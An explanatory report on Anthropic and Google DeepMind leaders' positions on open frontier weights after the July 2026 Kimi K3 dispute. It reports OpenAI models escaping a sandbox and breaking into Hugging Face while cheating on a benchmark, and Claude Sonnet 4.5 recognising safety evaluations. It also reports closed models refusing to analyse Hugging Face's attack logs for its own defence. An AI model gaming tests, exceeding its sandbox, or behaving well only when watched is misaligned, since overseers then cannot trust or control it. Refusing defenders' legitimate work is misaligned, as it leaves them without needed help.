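# What Anthropic and Google DeepMind leaders have said about open frontier weights

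## Open weights, the people quoted and the July 2026 dispute

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights on its own or its partners' servers and sells access. Other developers release open weights, which anyone can download. Leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which both build frontier models (the most capable so far), have warned that publishing the weights of very capable models is risky because nobody can undo a release. They don't object to all open weights. Google gives away a family of open models called Gemma, and in July 2026 it signed an open letter defending open weights, but Anthropic declined to sign.

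### What a developer publishes

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) divide an advanced model into training data, code and weights. The weights are the expensive part to produce because they hold the result of the whole training run. An open-weights release provides the weights and sometimes little else. As programmers use the term, "open source" means that an outsider should also be able to study the code and data, rebuild the model and pass it on. Many models that companies advertise as open source don't meet this standard.

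The Beijing startup Moonshot AI describes Kimi K3, the Chinese model that set off the July dispute, as open source. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reports that Moonshot put the full weights, a technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure online, but does not list any training data. The licence is a modified version of a standard permissive one. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of the weights as 1.56 terabytes. They fit on one ordinary hard drive, but running the model takes far more hardware than a household owns.

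Developers can write prohibitions into a licence, but they are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weights models were used in Chinese military work, which Meta's licence forbids.

Fine-tuning, one of two techniques that come up throughout the debate, is further training of an existing model. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own paperwork, and someone else might use the same process to train away the model's refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the computing cost of removing the safeguards from one strong Chinese model at a few thousand dollars. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it, and standard tests often missed the change.

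Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It requires many of the stronger model's answers but not its weights, so a company can keep its weights private and still lose some of its lead. Developers also routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, which is why almost nobody wants to outlaw the technique itself.

### The same model sold, stolen and published

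If a model can break into company networks without human help, its developer may train it to refuse such requests. What else the developer can do about misuse depends on where the weights are.

| Can the developer still… | Sold as a service | Stolen | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| monitor use? | Yes, requests pass through servers it can watch | Only among its own customers | Only among its own customers |
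| block an account? | Yes | The thief needs no account | Downloaders need no account |
| repair a safeguard? | Yes, for all users at once | Not in the thief's copy | Only in a new version, which nobody has to install |
| withdraw the model? | Yes | Not from the thief | No |

The first column makes the developer's control look stronger than it is in practice. A blocked customer can come back under another name, and the House Homeland Security Committee reports federal findings that major Chinese developers did something similar, using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. Withdrawing the model would not take those outputs back. But the developer can still respond. In October 2026, after reporting industrial-scale distillation attempts, Anthropic stopped users from editing their conversation history with its Claude models, which was a way to draw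 out the models' reasoning (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). No developer could impose such a change on weights already on other people's machines.

Theft and publication differ in who ends up with the model, although they look almost identical in the table. A government that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, so there may be only one new holder, whom the developer might never identify. Publication gives the model to everybody, including the companies whose networks it could attack, and they can use it to look for their own weak points. A thief can also publish the model by posting the files.

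Some control survives publication. Many customers will rent an open-weights model from a hosting company instead of running it themselves, and the host can watch for abuse and close accounts. But a customer who doesn't want to be watched can download the weights and run the model elsewhere. The July letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), agrees that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but it disagrees with Anthropic about what follows from this.

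### The speakers and their posts

Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and Jack Clark is one of its co-founders. Both held those positions throughout the July dispute.

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and was chief executive of Google DeepMind until 5 August 2026. That day, he and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become the unit's chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the unit's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president. Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Kavukcuoglu does not have the title of chief executive, answers to Pichai and oversees the development of the Gemini models. The date of a remark by Hassabis therefore matters, because he ran the laboratory until August 2026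 and has since been a senior adviser without day-to-day control.

### July 2026

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July. Fortune (2026) gave its size as 2.7 trillion parameters, or weights, though Moonshot's own figure at release was 2.8 trillion. Either figure would make it the largest open-weights language model available, ahead of DeepSeek V4 at 1.6 trillion. Axios reported in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, the part of programming that produces what users see, at roughly 40% lower cost.

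The model that started the dispute was more of a commercial shock than a security one, because it was less impressive in cyber capabilities, which safety people worry about most. On 23 July, the British and American government testing institutes published a joint evaluation that placed its cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models, as Axios reported in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

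By 20 July officials in Washington were discussing restrictions. Axios reported in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) that parts of the administration had considered four measures the year before: adding Chinese laboratories to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which bars Americans from supplying listed foreign organisations without a licence; issuing a security advisory to discourage American companies from using the laboratories' models; making companies that host the models liable for breaches, by order; and introducing supply-chain rules. Colleagues wary of regulation had blocked all four, but some of them had since left, and Kimi K3 gave officials who favoured restrictions a new argument.

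The proposals targeted Chinese models, most of which have open weights. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) said in a discussion of the proposals that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open weights as such. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable and called covert, industrial-scale distillation unacceptable. In the same statement, quoted in Nextgov's *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft* (2026), he expressed strong support for open-weights models.

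The letter came out on Friday 24 July. Its 25 signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and did not mention China or Moonshot. They included Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face (the main site for sharing open models), the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on a new personal X account, and that Microsoft's Satya Nadella also shared it.

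Google and OpenAI first abstained but signed before the weekend was over, according to Axios in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). That left Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory to decline. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, was among those who accused it of presenting its business interest as a concern for safety.

On Monday 27 July, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, as promised. The same day, Anthropic published Amodei's reply. In it, he rejects a ban on open weights and instead asks for chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

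That month, OpenAI models under test escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack logs on security grounds, so Hugging Face's staff used open models they could run themselves. Axios's *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* presents the break-in as a live test of Amodei's argument about control, though it is an odd test because the escaped models were OpenAI's own.

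### Signatories and policy since July

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gained signatories quickly. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft's page for the letter shows more than 270 as of 3 August. The page lists Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

American policy has moved too, mostly against particular Chinese companies. In early August the White House settled a framework under which developers may voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. Axios reports in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework excludes open models and, by its own terms, does not restrict them once released. A week earlier, Amodei had asked for mandatory testing that also covered open models.

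The Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they had, including third-party products built with DeepSeek's technology. The order exempts national security systems and lets agencies apply for exceptions. The order is dated 24 July, the same day as the letter, but the department published it only on 20 October, as Bot Mutiny reported in *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). Zhou found that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation or imposed a general ban.

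A finding from September may turn out to matter more than any of these measures. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an unnamed American frontier developer tested the newest open-weights model from the Chinese company Zhipu and found that it could build complete cyber exploits by itself. The developer judged its ability comparable to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months before. An American developer has an obvious interest in such a finding, but NIST, the government's standards institute, lent it some support by calling Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weights model released to date. If the comparison is right, the release lag (the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open one) was about five months in the area where it mattered most. Zhipu was already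 on the Entity List, so a listing evidently does not keep weights off the internet.

The two House committees published their findings on 20 November. They want the United States to build its own competitive open-weights models, track which Chinese models are in use and where, and punish illicit distillation. The committees examined three companies' adoption of Chinese models. One of the three, the delivery firm DoorDash, has signed the July letter.

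### How far to trust a letter, an interview or a release

A signed statement is the most considered kind of evidence, because someone has weighed the wording and readers can hold the author to it. It is also written to have an effect, often on a regulator, so the author's business interests matter. Anthropic sells access to closed models and is preparing to list on the stock market. Amodei concedes in the reply that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but denies that this was ever the aim. The other side has business interests too, as Nvidia sells chips to everyone who runs a model, open or closed. But business interest doesn't predict positions all that well, since Google and OpenAI also depend on closed models and they signed.

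A company's signature is even weaker evidence of what any one person there thinks. The letter lists Google without naming an individual, so it would be rash to attribute its views to Hassabis. Amodei wrote his reply in the first person, so its views can be attributed to him.

In interviews, people say things their press office would have cut, and they get asked about cases they would rather avoid. But they also speak loosely. They may say "open source" when they mean open weights, or warn about "powerful" models without saying how powerful. Reporters then simplify their words further. On 22 July 2026, Axios ran a piece headlined *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Within five days, OpenAI had signed a letter defending open models, and Amodei had called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

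A company's actions are harder to fake than its statements because they cost money, but they rarely have only one explanation. Google may give Gemma away because it thinks small open models are safe, or because developers who start on Gemma may later pay for Google's cloud. Anthropic may keep Claude's weights private because it fears misuse, or because it wants to protect a product it sells.

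## Written positions of Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis

Amodei and Hassabis each signed a policy statement in July 2026, and their positions on open weights are similar. Both want compulsory safety tests for the most capable models, whether or not the developer publishes the weights, and both would exempt weaker models. Neither asks for a ban on open weights, and neither spells out an answer to the hard question of how such a test would affect an open release.

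### Two fears and three measures

In *Our position on open-weights models*, which Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei ranks two fears. The greater one is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, builds stronger AI than the United States has and uses it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He thinks open weights hardly affect this risk, because the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry.

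His lesser fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they act on aims their developers never intended. He does think open weights may raise these risks, whatever country the model comes from, because the developer loses control of it. He does not object to open models without dangerous capabilities, which he calls a public good because they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them.

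Amodei proposes chip controls to address the fear of authoritarian states. He argues that because China makes few advanced chips, it can't train stronger models than America's without American chips. The controls would also help a little against misuse by making it harder to train models beyond the reach of American law. Action against industrial-scale distillation would support the chip controls, because distilling a model takes much less computing than training one from scratch. Amodei says distillation can't put China ahead but can bring it within a few months of the American frontier. His main proposal for addressing misuse and misalignment is mandatory testing, which wouldn't address secret military models because no government would submit them.

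In July, some officials were considering a ban that would have stopped American companies from using Chinese open models. Amodei thinks it would address neither fear. The Chinese army's models don't get weaker when an American delivery firm stops using Kimi, and people planning a biological attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His argument seems right about misuse but is less convincing about misalignment, because a law-abiding company could install an open model that then misbehaves in ways nobody there intended, and a ban on use would prevent that.

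Amodei acknowledges a larger gap in testing, his main remedy for misuse. Anyone can download a Chinese model from anywhere, so testing would have to be global, and the Chinese Communist Party, whose government he fears most, would have to agree to it. He thinks the party might agree, at least on biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too.

### Open weights in *The Adolescence of Technology*

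Amodei writes that he laid out both fears in an essay six months earlier. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, has one chapter on destruction by individuals and small groups and another on the seizure of power by states and other large actors. It does not mention open weights or open source anywhere, including in its 46 footnotes.

The omission matters because most of his defences assume that a company controls the model. To prevent biological attacks, he relies first on the developer to train the model to refuse and to add a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks output about biological weapons. He considers the classifier necessary because users can get around any model's refusals. It accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. Someone running downloaded weights can leave the classifier out and avoid that cost.

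Some of the essay's proposals would reduce the risk from open models. Chip controls limit who can train a strong one. Amodei also wants the law to make companies that produce DNA to order screen those orders for pathogens, and he wants investment in early detection, protective equipment and faster vaccines. These defences would work whichever model an attacker used, but most of them did not exist yet. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He also expects only limited help from biological defence, and says that preventive safeguards will be the main protection until technology shifts the balance. An open release removes much of that protection, so the omission is serious. The July statement only partly repairs it, with a few sentences on why open models are harder to control.

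Amodei also writes in July that he and Anthropic have "consistently advocated" all three measures. He supports chip controls in all his essays from 2026, but his position on mandatory testing has changed. In January he wanted to begin with transparency laws, which would require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results, and to add narrower rules as evidence came in, perhaps soon for biological weapons. By June, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had shown how much damage a model could do to computer security, and Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the time had come for binding regulation.

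### A standards body or an aviation-style agency

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, proposes an American standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates Wall Street under government oversight. Industry would pay most of the cost, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open source. The plan came out two days before Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, so it can't have been a reaction to that model.

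Frontier laboratories would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as computer security and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the American market. Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories if the danger became serious enough.

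Hassabis's only provision about open models is that the framework "could apply" to frontier models from any country, "whether they are open or closed". Models below the frontier, such as those from startups or universities, would be exempt. "Could" is tentative, but Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, which draws on an interview with him, reports that the rules "would" apply.

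Amodei's June essay uses the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the government agency that oversees aircraft safety, as its model. Alongside the essay, Anthropic published a detailed proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), which sets out who the rules would cover and what regulators could do.

| | Hassabis, July 2026 | Amodei and Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Industry-funded body under federal oversight | Government agency, possibly with licensed private evaluators |
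| Which models count | Those above set scores on benchmarks | Those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer also earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Is testing compulsory? | After a voluntary period | Yes, with independent evaluation within six months of the law |
| If a model fails | No deployment in the United States | Fines, a block on further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use |
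| Open weights | Same rules as closed models | Not mentioned |

Axios concludes that Amodei and Hassabis differ mainly over who should hold the authority. Even that difference is smaller than the comparison of FINRA with the FAA suggests, because Amodei would accept private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects.

Which models the rules cover matters more for open weights. Anthropic's thresholds depend on computing power and money, but a developer can use distillation to get a strong model with much less of both. A small laboratory could therefore publish a dangerous model without crossing the thresholds. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may come to need less computing power, and that a capability threshold may then make sense. By July, Amodei was asking for tests of "all sufficiently capable models", which is closer to Hassabis's proposal. Amodei also welcomed recent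 industry proposals in wording that nearly matches Hassabis's, without naming him.

Hassabis's benchmarks would cover a cheap but capable model. But he wants the standards body to keep updating the thresholds as AI improves. If they rise with the best closed models, an open model that trails those models by five months could stay just below the thresholds indefinitely, while gaining all the abilities that made people want a test. The body would need some fixed thresholds for dangerous capabilities as well as a changing definition of the frontier.

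The voluntary framework the White House settled on in August resembles the first stage of Hassabis's proposal, except that it covers only closed models. According to the trade outlet Forkast, it provides 30 days of early access for cybersecurity evaluation, run by a centre within NIST. Forkast objects that excluding open models gives developers who publish their weights a competitive advantage.

### Whether openness helps defenders

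Amodei accepts much of the July letter, including its claims that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. He also sees common ground on distillation. The signatories defend it as a widely used technique and warn policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. Amodei objects to industrial-scale distillation, and he endorses the letter's call for targeted legal and commercial remedies.

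Amodei disputes its claims that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards and that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely in both cases, and wants tests to settle the matter. The first claim has some merit, since outside researchers can examine published weights directly and try out repairs on them, but people who want to remove safeguards can experiment on the same files.

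He gives an example from biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into production. He had gone into more detail in January, explaining that a pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it and then organise vaccination and treatment for very large numbers of people. This difference would remain even if both sides had a better model.

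The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* reaches a similar conclusion but ties it more closely to the state of biological defence. It estimates that openly releasing models able to help with bioweapons would kill many people in expectation, because the necessary defences are not in place. Much stricter DNA screening would reduce the expected deaths, and the risk would disappear at some far higher level of defensive technology, so on this view a model too dangerous to publish now could become safe to publish later.

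Biology doesn't settle the question for computer security, however, as Amodei acknowledged in the January essay. He wrote that there was at least some hope of defence keeping up with attack in cyber, given enough investment. Software companies can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, but nobody can distribute a vaccine that quickly.

Hugging Face's experience supports this side of the argument. In July, the company found that commercial closed models would not analyse the logs of an attack on its own systems, so its staff turned to open models, which no vendor could restrict. The text of a request often doesn't show whether it comes from a victim studying an attack or someone planning the next one. Every safeguard that blocks attackers will block some defenders too, and there may be no time to appeal to the vendor in the middle of a break-in.

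How much the Hugging Face case counts against Amodei depends on how strong a model the defenders needed. If ordinary open models can analyse logs, the case is a good reason to keep them available, which he already supports. It would count more against him if the work had required a model that could also carry out serious attacks. Anthropic's framework offers defenders another option, in which the government helps developers verify users so that large numbers of defending organisations can have stronger cyber tools. That might have helped Hugging Face if someone had approved the company before the attack, but it would not help a small organisation that has never heard of the scheme.

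### Whether mandatory testing amounts to a ban

PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* describes the charge that Anthropic wants to ban open weights, and calls Amodei's denial unusually blunt for a corporate policy statement. A subtler version of the charge is that Amodei does not need to ask for a ban because mandatory testing would produce one.

Suppose two companies build equally capable models, either of which could provide enough virology knowledge to help build a weapon. One company sells access to its model, which is trained to refuse dangerous requests. A classifier catches most of the dangerous requests the model fails to refuse, and staff close suspicious accounts. The other company trains its model to refuse the same requests, then publishes the weights.

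Anthropic's framework would have evaluators judge models "as deployed", taking active safeguards into account. A company that sells access to its model can pass, but a company that publishes the weights of an equally capable model probably can't. Once the weights are public, the company has no control over whether users run a classifier or, as Özcan and colleagues warn, get round the trained refusals, so an evaluator has to assume that somebody will bypass these safeguards.

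In its section on security, Anthropic warns that deploying a model safely isn't enough if somebody can steal it or secretly copy it. This seems to imply that publishing such a model would also be unsafe.

A regulator could treat the two companies alike only by using a worse test. It could ignore safeguards, in which case the closed model would also fail and nobody could sell it. Or it could test the open model with its refusals intact, and so approve a version that many downloaders won't use. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* recommends that rules focus on capability, risk and enforceable controls rather than on openness alone. This is less neutral between open and closed models than it sounds, because a developer gives up enforceable controls by publishing a model.

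The charge is therefore largely right, but only about the most dangerous open models. A model that could do little harm even with its safeguards removed would pass. For more dangerous models, mandatory testing would in effect forbid publication until someone invents safeguards that survive fine-tuning or society's defences improve. Amodei is accurate when he says that he is not advocating a ban on open weights "as a category". He also says that testing, rather than prior assumption, should decide whether open models are riskier. But whoever writes the test has to choose whether to remove the safeguards first, and for a highly capable open model that choice may determine the result.

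The comparison with aviation also fails for open weights. The FAA can ground an aircraft after a crash. In June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model, but no agency can reverse a release that thousands of people have downloaded. The government could still fine the developer or delay its next model, but it could stop the current one only before release, so it would have good reason to be stricter with open releases.

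In January, Amodei reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had sometimes recognised that it was undergoing a safety evaluation, and warned that pre-release testing is much less certain if models behave well only when tested. A company that discovers such a failure in a closed model can retrain the model or take it offline, which is an argument for caution about open releases. But the possibility that tests miss such failures is also a reason to question relying on testing as much as Amodei did in July.

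Foreign models would be even harder to regulate. Under Hassabis's plan, a frontier model would eventually have to pass a test before deployment in the American market. If a Chinese developer ignored the test and posted its weights anyway, the US government would have little power over the developer, but it could punish American companies that hosted or used the model. Enforcing the test would mean forbidding American businesses to use an untested Chinese model, which is nearly the ban that Amodei considers pointless. Hassabis hopes the American effort will lead to shared international standards, and Amodei hopes China will cooperate, but neither says what should happen if China does not.

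### Commercial self-interest

During the July dispute, Axios observed that closed laboratories stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open models. David Sacks and other critics fear regulatory capture, in which rules written for safety end up protecting the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models.

All three of Amodei's measures would help Anthropic. Chip controls slow its Chinese competitors. Action against distillation protects the product that the White House accuses Moonshot of copying. Testing would burden rivals that publish capable weights the most. But he opposes the measure that would help most directly, a ban that would stop American businesses from choosing cheaper Chinese models over Claude. The rules he wants would also bind his own company. On the web page introducing its framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asks for penalties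 that scale with a developer's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. Big companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, but the thresholds would exempt the small ones.

Amodei returned to the subject in August, when he favoured "rules of the road" that would leave room for open weights while dealing with their particular risks, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and serving powerful models takes so much computing. He argued that open models relieve this only partly, since they need computing too. That is true of a model as large as Kimi K3, which almost nobody can run at home. But several hosting companies can offer the same open model and compete on price, so customers depend less on any one supplier.

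Amodei's safety and commercial motives are hardest to separate on the cost of safeguards. In January he worried that companies might drop their classifiers to save money, putting those that kept them at a disadvantage, and argued that no company could solve the problem alone. Anthropic pays for its classifiers, but someone running an open model doesn't have to use any. A rule that made everyone pay for classifiers would reduce the danger and also remove a competitor's price advantage, so his support for such a rule doesn't show which he cares about more.

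## Interviews, newsletters and testimony

Amodei and Hassabis both warned about open releases of very capable models years before they signed anything on the subject. Most of these warnings were spoken answers to questions, and they are less precise than the July 2026 statements. Amodei's remarks can seem contradictory because he told senators that open models were on a dangerous path and later told podcast hosts that openness was a red herring. Both remarks fit his signed position, though the second needs more qualification than he usually gave it.

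### Amodei at the Senate, July 2023

In late June 2026, Amodei's warning that open models were going down a "very dangerous path" spread across X and drew more than 5,000 posts. Noqta's *Amodei's Open-Source AI Warning Resurfaces, Igniting an 'Incumbent Moat' Backlash* (2026) reports that critics accused him of using safety to keep out competitors.

Amodei had given the warning three years earlier, on 25 July 2023, near the end of a hearing whose official record is the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108*. Senator Richard Blumenthal had asked the witnesses about open models, particularly Meta's LLaMA. The next day, his office quoted the phrase without its qualifications in *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*. Amodei made those qualifications in the same answer, although Noqta treats them as a more recent refinement.

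He said that open source was good for most sciences and that small and medium AI models posed no serious danger. He thought even the largest open models of the time carried limited risk, so strictly speaking, he wasn't sure he objected to anything yet. He worried about where further scaling would lead, and expected frontier models to pose biological risks within two or three years. He said that after an uncontrolled release, the matter is "entirely out of your hands". He acknowledged that someone might find a way to publish weights with guardrails that were harder to remove, and wanted the senators to challenge supporters of open release to do it.

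That is most of the position he signed in July 2026, including the exemption for weaker models. The date is also relevant to the accusation about motive. Amodei told John Collison on the Cheeky Pint podcast in mid-2025 that Anthropic had no revenue at the start of 2023 because it hadn't released a product. He was already forecasting $100 million for that year, so he had a business to protect, though a much smaller one than in 2026.

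Earlier in the hearing, Blumenthal had asked about "safety brakes" for AI systems. Amodei agreed that they made sense, because tests would sometimes, perhaps repeatedly, pass a model that turned out to be unsafe, and there had to be a way to recall it. He didn't connect this with his answer on open models, although a developer can't recall a model once its weights are public.

His main recommendation to Congress was enforced testing and auditing of AI models, which he compared to cars and aeroplanes. Two years later he was less keen on this. He told Collison that the first version of SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that the governor eventually vetoed, had been too prescriptive. The tests it required might soon look stupid, he said, and companies would then comply in letter but not in spirit. He preferred a newer bill, SB 53, which focused on making companies disclose their safety practices.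 His claim in July 2026 to have advocated mandatory testing consistently is therefore about half right, since he asked for it in 2023, moved towards disclosure, and returned to it in June 2026.

### The "red herring"

In early 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model, Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk asked Amodei about DeepSeek's decision to release the weights. Amodei said that whether the weights were available was "mostly" a red herring. He thought it mattered much more that a Chinese company had built a strong model at all. In commercial terms, he said, a model's strength accounted for 80 to 90% of how much it mattered as a competitor, and he had seen no sign that customers preferred open weights for their own sake.

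Amodei then extended the point to security, where it is harder to defend. He didn't want China to get a very powerful model by theft or by release, but neither would worry him if the model wasn't powerful. This is a sensible way to rank models by danger, but a company can try to prevent theft, whereas publishing the weights guarantees that China can get them. Openness is therefore a red herring only for models below some level of capability. Amodei seems to have meant this, because he referred Schneider to his Senate testimony that open models are fine up to a certain scale.

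He also suggested that, instead of giving China the weights, an American company could rent out its model for cancer research or energy production and block questions about hydrogen bombs. With the weights, China could use the model for anything. This is a good argument for closed models if the customer can rely on the supplier. But in June 2026, a US export-control order took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline worldwide. Noqta quotes the security researcher Niels Provos, who argued that month that nobody can revoke open weights by political order, and that users can keep the exact version they have tested.

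DeepSeek's model did worse than almost any other in Anthropic's tests for bioweapons information, with no blocks at all. Amodei didn't think it was dangerous yet, but thought models might become dangerous later in 2025 or in 2026, the same period he had given the Senate. He advised DeepSeek to take the risk seriously but didn't ask it to stop publishing.

He put the point more bluntly on the Big Technology Podcast of 30 July 2025, which The Singju Post transcribed. Answering a question about business competition, not safety, he told Alex Kantrowitz that when a new model comes out, "I don't care whether it's open source or not." He said that programmers can read source code and build on each other's work, but nobody can read a model's weights that way, so many of the usual benefits of open source don't carry over. Separately, he said that he judges a rival by whether its model is better than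 Anthropic's at the work Anthropic cares about, and he used the phrase "red herring" in making this second point. Fortune (2025) reported his remarks as a stronger claim, that there can be no such thing as open-source AI development because the models are opaque.

The first point is correct but incomplete. He admitted to Collison that people with the weights can fine-tune them, but wondered how much this adds if a company offers fine-tuning through its own service. For many customers it may add little. But a hospital that can't send records to an outside company needs to run the model itself, and it can do that without understanding the weights.

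### Amodei in August 2026

Amodei made his "rules of the road" remarks on social media on 15 August 2026, in response to criticism that his warnings had fed a public backlash against AI. The remarks were about power, whereas the signed statement had dealt with misuse and China. Fortune (2026) reports that he blamed the concentration of power on scaling laws, the regular improvement in models as developers spend more resources on them, and not on regulation. He thought open weights mostly shift power to whoever has the most chips.

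Amodei had told Schneider much the same a year and a half earlier. He said then that a citizen of a dictatorship gains little from having a model's weights on a flash drive if the state has the biggest clusters of chips and the most capacity to fine-tune. In August he proposed institutions instead, pointing to courts as a way of decentralising power. According to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026), he also endorsed a central regulator similar to FINRA. FINRA was Hassabis's model, whereas Amodei's in June had been the FAA, so this endorsement largely removed the main difference between their plans.

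### Hassabis's timetable

Hassabis has changed his mind less. On Google DeepMind's own podcast in 2024, he said that openness was almost always good, and Google had a record of it, having published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He made an exception for technology with both good and harmful uses, including AI as capable as a person. In his view, good scientists should have access to such technology without bad actors getting it too, and publishing weights gives it to both. He called an open release a "one-way door".

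He thought openness was fine for the models of 2024 but would become dangerous in two to four years, or once systems acted more independently. He tentatively suggested that laboratories might publish only models about a year behind the frontier, and he expected Google DeepMind to do this. He regarded the Gemma releases as roughly an example.

In July 2026, Hassabis told Axios that today's cyber risks were "warning shots". He said that within 18 months, or by about January 2028, open models beyond any government's control could have the same cyber abilities, along with far more dangerous biological and nuclear ones. That date falls within the window he gave in 2024, so he hadn't pushed his forecast back as it came closer. But Axios mostly paraphrases the forecast and gives no reasoning for the date, and the forecast is only that this could happen. Hassabis also stressed that the big laboratories'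 own closed models would pose risks.

His view of regulation did change. In 2024 he wanted governments to update existing rules in areas such as health and transport, learn to test frontier systems, and perhaps regulate in a couple of years. Two years later he proposed compulsory tests. These would cover, among other things, deception, the first danger he had wanted to test for in 2024. The plan does not include the one-year delay.

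### Clark on GPT-2 and Kimi K3

Clark had been involved in an earlier version of this argument. He was policy director at OpenAI in February 2019, when the company announced the language model GPT-2 and withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. Amodei also worked there and helped scale up the model. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full one in November. By then, two researchers from Brown University had released their own replica.

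Seven years later, Clark discussed Kimi K3 in *Import AI 465*, in the days between the model's unveiling and the publication of its weights. He wrote that most ideas about AI safety and policy assume that a few companies run the strongest models and that somebody can intervene, for instance by filtering requests or checking who the customers are. If Moonshot released the weights, he wrote, it would spread "broadly uncontrollable powerful AI". He expected a vast range of good effects, including a boom in new businesses and more independence for anyone able to run the model, but also "unknown unknowns".

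He wasn't especially impressed by K3. He found it brittle and suspected that Moonshot had tuned it to do well on benchmarks in a way that reduced its general ability somewhat. He was more struck by Moonshot's report that K3 had designed and checked a small chip in a single 48-hour run, a possible sign of AI systems helping to build better ones. He seems to have been more concerned about later systems than about K3.

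In the newsletter, Clark does not call for any restriction on open weights. He calls Hassabis's plan "reassuringly specific" and says that Anthropic's proposals are similar but have stronger enforcement. Each issue ends with a short story, and he lists the debate over open and closed models among the inspirations for this one. In it, a few enormous AI systems are at a standstill because they can predict each other, until one of them splits itself into thousands of smaller, less predictable systems. The world burns, and then things start to change again. The story closes with an image of Californian forests that burn worse because people prevented small fires. The story is not a policy proposal, but someone who simply wanted the weights locked up would be unlikely to write it.

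### How far open models trail in computer security

Clark's immediate worry came from a measurement by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the open models' lag, measured by release date, at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

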